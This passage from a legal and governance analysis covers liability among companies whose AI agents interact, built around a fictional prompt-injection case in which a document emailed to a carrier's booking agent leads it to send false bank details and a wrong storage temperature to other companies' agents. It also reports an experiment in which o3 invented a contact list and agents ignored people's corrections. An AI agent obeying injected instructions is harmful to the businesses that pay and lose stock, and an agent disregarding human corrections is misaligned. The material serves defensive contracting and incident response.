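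NIST's August post, which draws on the comments, also qualifies the advice to put a person in charge of sensitive actions. If an agent asks for approval too often, people start clicking "allow" without reading. NIST compares this with attacks that flood someone's phone with login requests until they accept one. It mentions that one way to reduce the number of requests is to use approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. This is a reason for the grocer to reserve human approval for events such as a change of bank details. If an employee had to approve two hundred routine messages a day, the carrier could argue that the approval was a formality.

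*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post in NIST's series, was published on 27 October 2026. Like the August post, it is not binding. NIST documents can gain legal force indirectly if a contract requires compliance with them. A claimant can also cite them to show what a reasonable company would have done, though a blog post carries less weight for this purpose than a finished standard.

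### Standards at the IETF and W3C

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that one IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites with cryptographic keys. This directly addresses agents of different companies, because the visitor and the website usually have different owners, and it would let a carrier recognise the grocer's agent.

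Another IETF group, AI Preferences, lets publishers state whether AI systems may use their content, for example for training. This has little bearing on liability, and Flanagan points out that it does not authenticate automated visitors or enforce publishers' wishes.

The IETF's work on delegation is closer to the warehouse's problem. "Transaction tokens" carry information about the original request through a series of calls, so that an agent's permission can shrink with each step. Such a token could show the warehouse that the purchasing agent had permission to announce a delivery time but not to change a temperature. However, the IETF designed these tokens for systems within one trusted domain, usually a single organisation. The OAuth group has also worked on carrying identity and permissions between domains, but the companies must still decide whose statements they will trust.

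The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a format for such statements called "verifiable credentials". These are digitally signed claims by one party about another. The format's second version became an official W3C recommendation in May 2025. A business register or an industry association could use these credentials to certify that an agent belongs to a particular carrier. W3C also hosts a community group on protocols for agents, whose reports are not official W3C standards.

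Nobody has to follow IETF or W3C standards unless a law or a contract refers to them. The standards could make it much easier to establish which company is behind an agent, but they don't determine what that company owes.

### Singapore's framework and the cybersecurity agencies' guidance

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. It advises companies to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make identifiable people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

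Singapore's framework covers outside parties more than most of the technical standards do. It says a company should settle in advance, partly through contracts, how responsibility is divided among model developers, agent vendors and deployers. That would help the grocer deal with its own vendor, but it would help the warehouse much less, because the warehouse has no contract with the carrier or the carrier's vendor.

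The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies followed with joint guidance in April 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies call on developers, vendors and operators to use several layers of defence and strict access controls. They also recommend continuous authentication, with a central point that decides whether to allow each action.

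This guidance is also advisory, and it covers vendors as well as the companies that run agents. But a central decision point works best within a single organisation. The grocer can route all its own agent's actions through one system, but it would be reluctant to let the carrier or the warehouse approve its payments.

The agencies' advice on privileges is easier to apply between companies. They warn that poorly managed privileges can turn an agent's minor fault into a catastrophe. In the fictional case, the false message would have cost the grocer far less if the purchasing agent had lacked permission to change a supplier's bank account.

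### Roles under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law that assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its authority in the course of its business. The Act can also reach companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

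For a single agent, these roles are fairly clear. The carrier's vendor is the provider of the booking agent, and the carrier is its deployer. If the carrier sold the agent to other hauliers under its own brand, the carrier could also become a provider.

The roles are harder to apply when the purchasing agent chooses a booking agent while it works. The grocer benefits from the booking agent and gives it a task but can't configure or supervise it, so it is hard to say that the grocer uses the agent "under its authority". The more natural reading is that the carrier remains the booking agent's only deployer. On that reading, no company is responsible under the Act for overseeing the combination, although the harm came from how the agents interacted.

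The provider role has a similar gap. One could treat the three connected agents as a single AI system, but no company developed that system or put its name on it. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of the components and services it integrates, which is only possible if the provider knows its suppliers. When an agent selects a partner from a directory in two seconds, there is no written agreement, and the agent's vendor may never have heard of the partner.

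The high-risk category also leaves out much ordinary commerce. It covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, along with safety components of certain regulated products. Booking a truck or setting a food warehouse's temperature would probably fall outside it. If the same grocer used an agent to rank applicants for driving jobs, the strict rules would generally apply once they take effect.

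In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone most duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, deployers therefore do not yet have to meet the Act's requirements to oversee high-risk systems and keep their logs.

Other parts of the Act already apply:

- The bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, took effect in February 2025.
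- Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give vendors that build on them information about the models' abilities and limits. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.
- Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

None of these duties would help the grocer or the warehouse much. A vendor that builds on a model is entitled to information about it, but a company that later deals with the finished agent has no equivalent right. The duty to disclose that a system is AI protects people, so it doesn't require one agent to identify itself to another. The Act also relies mainly on regulators and fines for enforcement. It doesn't create a general right to compensation, although a breach may help a claimant prove fault under national law.

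### Payment networks can bind their members

Unlike the protocol bodies, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can refuse to admit a participant, penalise a bank that breaks the rules and decide which side bears the loss from a disputed payment. Banks agree to follow a network's rulebook and bind merchants to the relevant parts through their own contracts.

The networks have begun bringing agents into this system. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, Visa-approved shopping agents sign their requests, and merchants can check the signatures against keys that Visa publishes. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers tied to the permission the cardholder granted. Either network can cut off a misbehaving agent, and merchants don't have to investigate every agent themselves.

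Google published its Agent Payments Protocol as an open standard in September 2025. Under the protocol, a buyer signs a "mandate" that records what an agent may purchase and on what terms. A mandate is close to the proof of authority that was missing when the grocer's agent contacted the warehouse. But publishing the format doesn't oblige a merchant or a bank to honour a mandate, or to bear the loss if the agent exceeds it. A payment network could add those obligations by writing the format into its rules.

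The grocer's $0.6m probably went out by bank transfer, so the card networks' dispute procedures would not apply. In the United States, many such transfers run through the ACH network, which follows the rules of an association called Nacha. Since June 2026, these rules have required all businesses that send ACH payments to have risk-based procedures for identifying fraudulent ones, whether an employee or an agent starts the payment. A grocer whose agent could pay a new account without any check might therefore have broken its agreement with its bank.

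Payment rules would not cover the spoiled stock, the lost business or the sick shopper, and the warehouse may have no part in the transaction. They also depend on a central operator that every participant needs, whereas a company can leave A2A and still send messages to its partners' agents. For losses beyond the payment itself, the carrier, the grocer and the warehouse have to write and sign any shared rules themselves.

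## Contracts to sign before agents connect

The best time for companies to agree on shared rules is before their agents start communicating. After a loss, each company knows which rule would favour it, and by then the agents may have made agreements of their own.

### When an agent's acceptance binds its company

*Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that US law has to attribute whatever an AI agent does to a person or a company, even if nobody intended it. The main statute on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), which every state except New York has enacted. Section 14 lets two companies' electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. If the grocer's agent asks for a truck at $1,900 and the carrier's agent confirms, the companies probably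 have a contract.

UETA applies only if both companies agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer this from their conduct, and giving another company's agent a login would be good evidence. New York has its own statute. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the company.

Section 14 removes the objection that no human took part. General contract law still determines what the terms are and whether the agent had authority to accept them. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, an analysis by the US law firm Venable, sets out three ways a company can be bound. The company may have given the agent actual authority. It may have led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority (apparent authority). Or it may have learned of an unauthorised act and accepted the benefits (ratification).

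Courts developed these doctrines for human representatives, and Venable notes that US courts have not directly decided how the doctrines apply to AI agents. It cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a chatbot's inaccurate statement. A passenger had read the statement, so the tribunal didn't have to consider what another company's agent could reasonably believe.

Section 10 of UETA also covers changes and errors that occur when a message is transmitted between the parties. If the parties agreed on a procedure to detect errors and only one followed it, that party can escape the effect of any error the procedure would have caught. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent can also undo it if the agent offered no chance to correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything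 received, and not have benefited from it. In all other cases, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

Section 10 of UETA gives the grocer little help. No individual made a mistake in dealing with the carrier's agent, and the false bank details arrived exactly as that agent sent them, so a court may well find no error in transmission. The companies can improve their position by agreeing on a procedure for detecting errors, which under UETA can be as simple as calling the sender back.

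The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, addressed the problem more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Between the parties to a contract, an automated system's action is attributed according to the procedure they agreed on or, if they agreed on none, to the party that uses the system for that purpose. The other party cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, but companies can copy its rules into their contracts.

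### When a compromised agent accepts terms

Suppose an attacker makes the carrier's booking agent accept forty loads from an honest food exporter at $100 each, when the usual price is $2,000. The exporter's agent uses its own login and receives a genuine acceptance from the carrier's server. It is unclear whether the carrier has to haul the food.

A court might compare the hijacked agent's actions to a forged signature, which normally doesn't bind the company whose name it bears, or to those of an employee who signed a contract because a fraudster lied to them. The deceived employee seems closer, because the booking agent ran on the carrier's account with permissions the carrier had granted, and the attacker influenced it by feeding it a document. Forgery would be the better comparison if the attacker had stolen the carrier's login and used it with different software.

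Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US case law, a company deceived by an outsider can generally cancel the contract if it was justified in relying on the lie. It loses this right if the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the deception, and gave something of value or materially relied on the deal. A price of $100 should have made the exporter suspicious, so the carrier could probably cancel. At $1,900, the exporter would have noticed nothing, and if it had already turned down another carrier, the exporter could probably enforce the contract. UNCITRAL's rule on surprises would lead to similar results.

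The carrier can also lose its right to cancel through its own behaviour. If it discovers the attack and hauls the first ten loads anyway, the exporter can argue that the carrier ratified the contract. The carrier should reject the contract in writing as soon as it learns of the attack.

A compromised agent can also propose terms that favour its own company. The booking agent might send the grocer new conditions that waive all claims against the carrier, and the purchasing agent might accept them. The carrier would struggle to enforce the waiver, because its system caused the grocer's mistake, but the grocer would still have to litigate. A signed agreement can prevent this with one sentence: "No message between agents changes this agreement; only a document signed by an officer of each company does." Employees have to follow this rule, because a court may find that a company has waived it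 by regularly accepting changes made by agents.

### Which agents, what authority and how much security

A contract first has to identify the agents it covers. If it lists them by name, each company knows exactly which agents it is dealing with, but the list goes out of date. If the contract covers "Booking Agent, version 2.1" and the vendor installs version 2.2 overnight, the carrier can argue that the new version isn't covered. The grocer would rather the contract cover any software that uses the carrier's credentials, whoever built or hosts it. The carrier would then be responsible for what a thief does with stolen credentials, so it will want that responsibility to end once it reports the theft.

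The next clause limits what each agent may agree to. Narrower limits protect the agent's owner but slow trade. The other company has to know the limits, because a secret limit generally doesn't defeat apparent authority. A promise that agents will "act within their authorised scope" is nearly useless, since neither company can look up the other's scope. The grocer and the carrier could instead agree that their agents may book trucks for up to $4,000 each, and that a change to bank details or storage conditions has no effect until a named employee confirms it by calling a number printed in the contract. This would also protect the carrier, because the grocer could not reasonably claim that it believed the booking agent could change the bank details.

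A harder question is whether a security warranty should promise a result or an effort. The grocer would like the carrier to promise that its agent will never send a malicious instruction, because then the grocer would not have to prove that the carrier was careless. The carrier can reasonably refuse, because no known method makes a language model immune to prompt injection. But a promise of "reasonable" or "industry-standard" security is too loose, because agents have few settled standards and each side would hire an expert to define them after the loss.

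Specific measures are a better basis for a warranty. The carrier could promise to give each agent its own credentials, keep outside documents away from any agent that can send payment instructions, fix serious flaws within a set number of days, and test the agent after every model change. The grocer would then only need to show that the carrier omitted one of these steps and that the omission caused the loss. The promises should last as long as the connection does, because a warranty that the agent was secure on the day of signing would offer little protection a year later.

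### Disconnecting, giving notice and opening the records

If the grocer suspects that the carrier's agent is compromised, it should be able to disconnect first and talk afterwards. The carrier will object that a false alarm could leave its trucks empty for a day. A fair compromise lets either company suspend the connection on reasonable suspicion, protects it from claims if it acted in good faith, and requires the two companies to talk within a few hours. Such a clause can fail if it stops new messages but leaves open tasks running, so that the warehouse still receives the wrong temperature. It can also fail if the contract charges the grocer for a minimum number of bookings while the connection is down, because the employee on night duty will then hesitate to disconnect.

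A notice clause needs a trigger, a deadline and a recipient. Lawyers for the originating company often want the deadline to run from a confirmed breach, because early reports are often wrong and may look like admissions. But confirmation can take weeks, and the grocer could stop a false payment only in the first hours. The companies can start the deadline at a reasonable suspicion instead and agree that giving notice is not an admission. They should also define "incident" broadly, because many notice clauses cover only breaches of personal data, and a changed bank account number might not qualify.

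The companies also have to decide who may see the records. Full logs would show the grocer what happened, but they may also contain the carrier's trade secrets and other customers' orders. One solution is for each company to keep its logs for a fixed period and, after an incident, give the relevant ones to a neutral expert. The clause should state the period, because a duty to provide "reasonable cooperation" doesn't help if the carrier deletes its logs after thirty days. It should also list what to record, including task numbers, human approvals and the source of each instruction.

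Some contracts make one side's records decisive. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), the bank's records of a customer's instructions are binding unless they contain a manifest error. A bank can defend this as a way to avoid long disputes over who clicked what. The same clause would be risky between two companies' agents, because if the agent of the company keeping the records were compromised, the binding records would include whatever that agent had written.

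### Who pays, and how much

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's specified losses. The main choice is whether the originating company pays only if it broke a promise or whenever its agent causes harm. Requiring payment regardless of fault is simple and gives the carrier, which controls the booking agent, a reason to spend more on security, but it gives the grocer less reason to check what its own agent accepts. The companies could reduce the payment if the grocer skipped an agreed check, such as the phone call about bank details.

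Many commercial indemnities cover only third-party claims, so they would not cover the grocer's false payments, which are its own loss. The clause has to state that it also covers the other company's direct losses from a compromised agent.

A liability cap limits what one company can owe the other. Suppliers usually want to tie it to their fees, because a vendor that earns $50,000 a year from a customer cannot sensibly cover a $10m loss. Customers reply that fees are a poor guide to risk, since an agent that costs little can still send a large payment. A cap based on fees "paid in the previous twelve months" can be close to zero if an attack comes in the first month. The companies should also settle whether the cap applies to each incident or to the whole contract, and whether it limits the indemnity too. Courts sometimes refuse to let a grossly negligent company rely on a cap.

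A company owes nothing for excluded losses, however high the cap. Suppliers commonly exclude lost profits because they can't predict how much business a customer will lose. They often also exclude "indirect or consequential" losses, a phrase that causes many disputes. The carrier might argue that even the false payments were an indirect result of its agent's message. The grocer should insist on a list of covered losses that names false payments, spoiled goods, investigation costs and the cost of legally required notices.

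A right to payment has value only if the other company can pay. The grocer can require the carrier to hold a minimum amount of insurance, though the carrier would probably raise its prices to cover the premiums. The grocer should ask for the policy terms as well as the certificate, since a cyber policy may exclude or limit coverage for payments that the insured company's own system approved.

### Subcontractors' agents and disputes

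The booking agent may pass part of its task to an agent the grocer has never heard of. The grocer can forbid this, approve each subcontractor in advance, or allow it if the carrier accepts responsibility for every agent it brings in. A ban is safest but defeats much of the purpose of an agent that finds its own partners, and an approved list is slow to update. Making the carrier responsible is usually the most practical option, and it gives the carrier a reason to choose well. The clause should cover any agent that receives the task or its data. If it refers only to "subcontractors", the carrier can argue that the term doesn't include an agent picked from a public directory.

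The last clause deals with disputes. Arbitration is private, and the companies can choose an arbitrator who understands software. But an arbitrator generally has power only over companies that agreed to that arbitration. The grocer might persuade one arbitrator that the booking agent was badly built, and the vendor might then persuade another that it was built well. The carrier would lose both cases and pay the whole bill. To prevent this, every contract in the chain should let the parties combine related disputes in one proceeding. Each company also needs the right to ask a court for an urgent order preserving the logs, because choosing an arbitrator can take weeks.

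### Terms that companies already use

Large suppliers offer standard terms that smaller customers can rarely change. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's business terms both limited liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months and excluded lost profits. Salesforce, which sells agents under the name Agentforce, used the same twelve-month measure in its main subscription agreement. All three companies promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but that would not help a customer whose agent obeyed an attacker. If the carrier's vendor paid a developer $40,000 a year for its model under such terms, it could recover at most about that amount. Suppliers revise these terms often, so a customer should keep a copy of the version it accepted.

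Banks began to write terms about agents in 2026. In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reported that Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase had moved to restrict such access. Bank of America said it would keep its limits until it had worked out who is ultimately liable for payments an AI authorises, and that a person should approve money leaving an account. In November, Citi added a warning about outside agents to its online user agreement, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). The UK version of Chase's *App Licence Agreement* forbids customers from letting an AI agent use their account, with an exception.

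Wells Fargo allows outside agents but puts much of the risk on the customer. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since 24 November, lets the bank treat a request from a customer's AI tool as if it came directly from the customer. The customer is responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank may block certain tools. Customers accepted these terms by continuing to use the service. A customer who allows someone else into an account is also responsible for what that person does through the bank's own AI tools.

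California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses from AI agents to their customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Banks can argue that they can't see what a customer told an agent to do, and that the customer chose the agent. But many customers can't judge an agent's security, while a bank can recognise an unusual payment and stop it.

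Consumer protection law may not fill the gap. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a US banking trade group, points out that the federal limit on a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments may not apply if the consumer gave an agent the card or login it used to pay. The grocer is a business, so that limit would not protect it in any case.

Older bank terms already put a business in a weak position. Citibank's *Terms & Conditions* for online banking, which predate the November changes, make business customers responsible for unauthorised access with their login codes, including by third parties. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2024) covers wire transfers and has several clauses that would hurt the grocer:

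- Citibank treats a request made with the right login and codes as authorised, whoever is actually using the account.
- Its security procedure checks who authorised a transfer and is not meant to detect mistakes in the instruction.
- A payment may be final even if the account number doesn't belong to the named recipient.
- For a domestic wire, the customer has thirty days to report an error and one year to sue.

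If the grocer had such an agreement, its agent could name the carrier as the recipient, enter the attacker's account number and send the money irreversibly. State law on business wire transfers limits what a bank can impose. The bank has to act in good faith, and its security procedure generally has to be commercially reasonable. But the grocer's agent sent this payment with the grocer's login, so the bank would probably not have to refund it. The grocer's main hope of recovering the $0.6m is therefore its claim against the carrier.

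### What the grocer and the carrier recover

Suppose the carrier broke its security promises to the grocer, and the vendor broke its promises to the carrier. The carrier's contract caps its liability at $1m and excludes lost business. The vendor's contract caps its liability at $0.25m and counts what the carrier has to pay the grocer as a covered loss.

The grocer lost $2.4m. Of this, $1.5m is lost business, which the contract excludes, so the grocer bears it. The other $0.9m, from the false payments and the investigation, is below the cap, so the carrier owes all of it. The carrier can recover $0.25m from its vendor and bears the remaining $0.65m.

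Many customers ask for a higher cap on losses from security breaches. The table shows what happens if the carrier agrees to a $3m cap on these losses, with and without the exclusion of lost business. In the last row, the vendor's cap also rises, to $1m.

| Contract terms | Grocer recovers | Grocer keeps | Vendor pays carrier | Carrier bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m cap, lost business excluded | $0.9m | $1.5m | $0.25m | $0.65m |
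| $3m cap, lost business excluded | $0.9m | $1.5m | $0.25m | $0.65m |
| $1m cap, lost business covered | $1m | $1.4m | $0.25m | $0.75m |
| $3m cap, lost business covered | $2.4m | $0 | $0.25m | $2.15m |
| $3m cap, lost business covered, vendor's cap $1m | $2.4m | $0 | $1m | $1.4m |

Tripling the cap alone gains the grocer nothing, because the exclusion already prevents it from claiming most of its loss. Covering lost business but keeping the old cap gains it only $0.1m. Accepting the exclusion in return for a higher cap is therefore a poor trade, and the grocer has to negotiate both terms together.

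The higher cap can still matter if the grocer has to compensate others. If the warehouse makes the grocer pay for the $0.4m of spoiled stock, and the carrier's contract covers such claims, the grocer's covered losses rise to $1.3m. The $1m cap would leave $0.3m of that unpaid, while the $3m cap would cover everything except the grocer's own lost business.

The carrier should compare its two contracts before it signs either. If it accepts a $3m cap on its liability to the grocer while its vendor's liability to it is capped at $0.25m, it takes on most of the risk of software it didn't build. It might accept this for a valuable customer, but it should then set its prices and insurance to reflect that risk.

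### Why the warehouse cannot use the carrier's contract

The carrier made its security promises only to the grocer. The warehouse is not a party to that contract, so it normally can't enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity.

US law makes an exception for third-party beneficiaries, who can enforce a contract if the parties intended to give them that right. The warehouse would need evidence of that intention, such as a clause requiring the carrier to protect the grocer's storage partners. Showing that it would have benefited if the carrier had kept its promise isn't enough. Many commercial contracts state that they create no rights for third parties, which usually defeats such a claim.

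European rules vary by country. German courts sometimes extend a contract's duties of care to an outsider who is exposed to the supplier's performance in much the same way as the customer. The customer must have an interest in protecting the outsider, and the supplier must have been able to recognise this. The outsider must also need the protection, which usually means having no equivalent contract claim of its own. The warehouse might not meet this last condition if it has such a claim against the grocer.

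In the United States too, the warehouse's obvious contract claim is against the grocer. The grocer could then try to recover the money from the carrier, and the carrier from its vendor. This works only if every company in the chain broke a promise and can pay. If the grocer promised the warehouse nothing about its agent's instructions, or goes bankrupt, the warehouse is left with a negligence claim against the carrier.

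The carrier and the grocer could close part of the gap by naming the warehouse as a beneficiary in their contract. The carrier might accept this for one known warehouse, but it is unlikely to do so for every company the grocer's agent may contact, because it could not estimate the cost.

### One agreement for every participant

A framework agreement is a single contract that all participants sign, so that each company makes its promises directly to all the others. It creates what Reid and colleagues call federated governance. US healthcare organisations have for years exchanged patient records under a similar contract, the Data Use and Reciprocal Support Agreement, so that each pair of organisations doesn't have to negotiate a separate one.

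In a framework for agents, an administrator, such as a trade association or a marketplace, could keep the rulebook and a register of member companies and their agents. A new company would sign a short document that binds it to the rulebook and gives it rights against every company that has already joined. Each member would configure its agents to accept tasks only from registered agents. If an agent is compromised, its owner would have to warn the administrator, which could suspend the agent throughout the network. The warehouse would then have its own right to demand the carrier's logs, and its own claim if the carrier broke the security rules.

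If the rulebook included the carrier's $1m cap and its exclusion of lost business, the warehouse could claim $0.4m for its stock but would have to absorb its $0.5m of lost business. The grocer would again claim $0.9m. If the cap applied separately to each claimant, the carrier would pay both in full, a total of $1.3m. If it applied to the whole incident, the two would share $1m, and a split in proportion to their claims would give the grocer about $0.69m and the warehouse about $0.31m. A shared cap makes the carrier's worst case predictable, but each additional victim reduces what the others get.

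The carrier may ask why it should promise anything to a warehouse it doesn't trade with. It would get the same promises in return, which would matter if the next attack started at the warehouse. The carrier could also ask for the framework to replace negligence claims between participants, so that it would owe a limited and predictable amount. The warehouse should think carefully before agreeing, because it would gain a fairly certain $0.4m but give up any chance of recovering its lost business from the carrier in court.

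Frameworks have drawbacks too. Negotiations among dozens of companies are slow, and the security rules may end up only as strict as the least careful member will accept. Large companies may write the rulebook to suit themselves. Members that compete also have to keep prices and customer lists out of the shared records, or they risk breaking competition law. The framework binds only the companies that sign it, so the carrier's vendor remains outside unless the rulebook requires vendors to join. The shopper, who has signed nothing, neither gains nor loses rights under it.

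## After an incident: stopping the spread, reporting it and reconstructing the chain

A contract can give the grocer the right to disconnect the carrier's agent, but someone has to notice the problem and use that right. Suppose the false instructions arrive at 9:14 a.m., and at noon the grocer's bank asks about a payment to an unfamiliar account. By then the purchasing agent has sent the attacker $0.4m, another $0.2m is due to go out that afternoon, and the warehouse's cold room is warming.

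### The first hours

The grocer should first block all messages to and from the carrier's agent. It should also cut its own agent's connection to the warehouse, because it doesn't yet know what that agent has passed on. Once the carrier hears of the problem, it should disconnect the booking agent from every customer. Disconnecting an agent is better than reinstalling it, which can erase its memory and the evidence stored there.

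None of this requires knowing the cause. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, points out that finding the cause can take weeks. It recommends that companies write a short-term containment plan for every AI system before they start using it. The grocer would lose some bookings in a false alarm, but waiting until evening to be certain would cost it $0.2m.

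The next step is to withdraw the agent's permissions. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowered its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while the agent was negotiating to buy server hardware. The agent had checked its authority only at the start, so it closed the deal above the new limit. The grocer therefore also has to stop tasks already in progress, including any that its agent gave to helper agents, and ask its bank to recall the transfers. If the $0.2m goes out after noon because nobody did this, the carrier can refuse to cover it, since a claimant generally can't recover a loss it could reasonably have avoided.

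The companies then have to warn each other, by phone rather than through their agents. The carrier should call every company its agent has dealt with since the attack began, and the grocer should call the warehouse. If the grocer knows about the false temperature and says nothing, more stock spoils every hour and the warehouse's claim against the grocer gets stronger.

A useful warning states what happened, when, and what to block. The grocer can act on a statement like "Our server sent you false bank details at 9:14." An admission like "Our agent was badly secured" doesn't help anyone stop the spread, may turn out to be wrong, and gives the grocer evidence against the carrier. It may also endanger the carrier's insurance, because many liability policies forbid the insured to admit fault without the insurer's consent.

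Each company should copy its records before it repairs anything. Ordinary network logs don't show a prompt injection. According to RockCyber, guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to the agent's memory. A company has to start recording these before an incident. Afterwards it should switch off automatic deletion and ask its vendor and model developer to do the same. In US federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit has to take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If it loses them, the court can order measures to offset the disadvantage to the other side. If it destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company.

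Reporting to the authorities overlaps with reconstructing the chain because the first reporting deadlines expire before anyone knows everything that happened. Early reports should separate established facts from guesses, since an opponent in a lawsuit can quote a wrong guess years later. Companies often have outside lawyers commission the investigation to keep drafts confidential, although US courts have ordered some companies to hand over the results. Fixing the flaw quickly carries less legal risk than many managers fear, because US federal courts generally don't admit a repair made after the incident as proof of negligence.

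### What a handoff record has to hold

A usable record of a handoff identifies the agent and its version, the company or person it was acting for, the instruction it received, what it did or sent in response, and the time. The version matters because a vendor may update an agent overnight, after which nobody can test the version that failed. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, since two copies of the same agent can behave differently. They also suggest recording how the receiving agent interpreted a message, which helps an investigator find where a misunderstanding began.

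OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, offers a common format. It assigns one trace number to a series of operations, and gives each operation its own number and a reference to the operation that started it. Its conventions for AI agents add standard names for the agent, the model, the conversation and each use of a tool. If the carrier's and the grocer's systems pass the trace number along with their messages, an investigator can match their logs automatically.

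The conventions leave gaps that matter in a liability dispute. Recording the text of messages is optional because the text may contain personal data or trade secrets. A company that keeps the default settings may therefore be able to prove that a message arrived but not what it contained. The conventions also have no standard field for the company an agent acts for. And a receiving company may start a new trace at its boundary for security reasons, which breaks the link to the earlier trace unless the company also stores the old trace number.

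### Joining the records of several companies

Reid and colleagues call the result of such missing links a "broken attribution chain". Each company can log its own agents thoroughly, but its logs, identifiers and monitoring stay within its own systems. A shared login also breaks the chain, as does an agent that serves many customers without recording which one it was serving.

To make the chain traceable, Reid and colleagues propose a shared way to identify agents, a log that reveals tampering, and records that each company signs for its own agents. The carrier's system would compute a short code, called a hash, from every message it sends, and the grocer's system would do the same for every message it receives. If the two hashes match, both companies handled an identical message. Each company would sign its records and deposit their hashes every hour with the other companies or a neutral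 party, so that nobody could change the records after a loss without being detected.

As Reid and colleagues note, a signature shows only that a company committed itself to the accuracy of its record, not that the recorded event took place. If a compromised agent can write to its own log, the company may sign a false entry in good faith. Software that the agent can't access should therefore keep the log.

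Tracing data by origin adds information about content by labeling each piece of data with its source when it arrives and keeping the label attached as the data moves. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts while working with three other agents. Another agent created an empty file under the list's name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist. A label showing that an agent had created the file without any source would have exposed the mistake.

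Labels are less precise once data passes through a language model. The system usually can't trace a sentence to the inputs that produced it, so the safe approach is to give the output the labels of all the model's inputs. If the booking agent had read forty documents, its message would carry forty labels. The labels would still narrow the search, but an investigator would have to open the documents to find the false bank details.

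Some failures have no single cause, because several agents can each take a reasonable step and still produce a harmful result together. Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the agents as a group, however good the records are.

### The example's chain, with and without the grocer's log

With complete records, the chain in the fictional case would look like this:

| Time | Agent and version | Acting for | Instruction received | What it did | Origin of the content |
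|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Booking agent 2.1 | Carrier | Read an emailed document | Stored new bank details and a temperature of 12°C | Document 17, outside sender |
| 9:14 | Booking agent 2.1 | Carrier | Book a truck | Sent a confirmation, the bank details and the temperature | Grocer's request, document 17 |
| 9:15 | Purchasing agent 3.0 | Grocer | Carrier's reply | Changed the carrier's bank details and began paying | Carrier's reply, document 17 |
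| 9:16 | Purchasing agent 3.0 | Grocer | Carrier's reply | Told the warehouse to store food at 12°C | Carrier's reply, document 17 |
| 9:17 | Storage agent 1.4 | Warehouse | Grocer's message | Raised the setting from 4°C to 12°C | Grocer's message, carrier's reply, document 17 |

The warehouse can use these records to trace its spoiled stock to the carrier. The records also help the carrier by showing that no employee of the grocer approved the new bank details.

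Suppose the grocer's log is gone and the companies did not label data by origin. The carrier's record shows that its agent sent a temperature of 12°C at 9:14, and the warehouse's record shows that the grocer's purchasing agent sent the same figure two minutes later. Nothing proves that the purchasing agent took the figure from the carrier, since it could have come from an employee or a misread delivery note. A civil court needs only to find the warehouse's account more likely than not, and the unusual figure and the short gap might be enough. But the warehouse has lost its direct evidence, so the carrier can dispute where the figure came from. The bank's records still prove the payments, but they don't show why the agent made them.

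If the message had carried its labels, the warehouse's own record would still list document 17. The carrier could argue that the grocer's system had attached the wrong label, but would have to explain how the grocer knew about a document in the carrier's mailbox.

If the carrier's log were lost, the grocer could still prove that the false instructions came from the carrier's system, provided the carrier had signed its messages. But the grocer could not show that an outside document had caused them, or which security promise the carrier had broken. The carrier would also have little evidence for a claim against its vendor.

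The grocer has reasons both to keep its log and to delete it, because the same two entries support its claim against the carrier and the warehouse's claim against the grocer. This is a good reason to deposit hashes of the records with a neutral party. The hashes would show that the records had existed even if the grocer later deleted them.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

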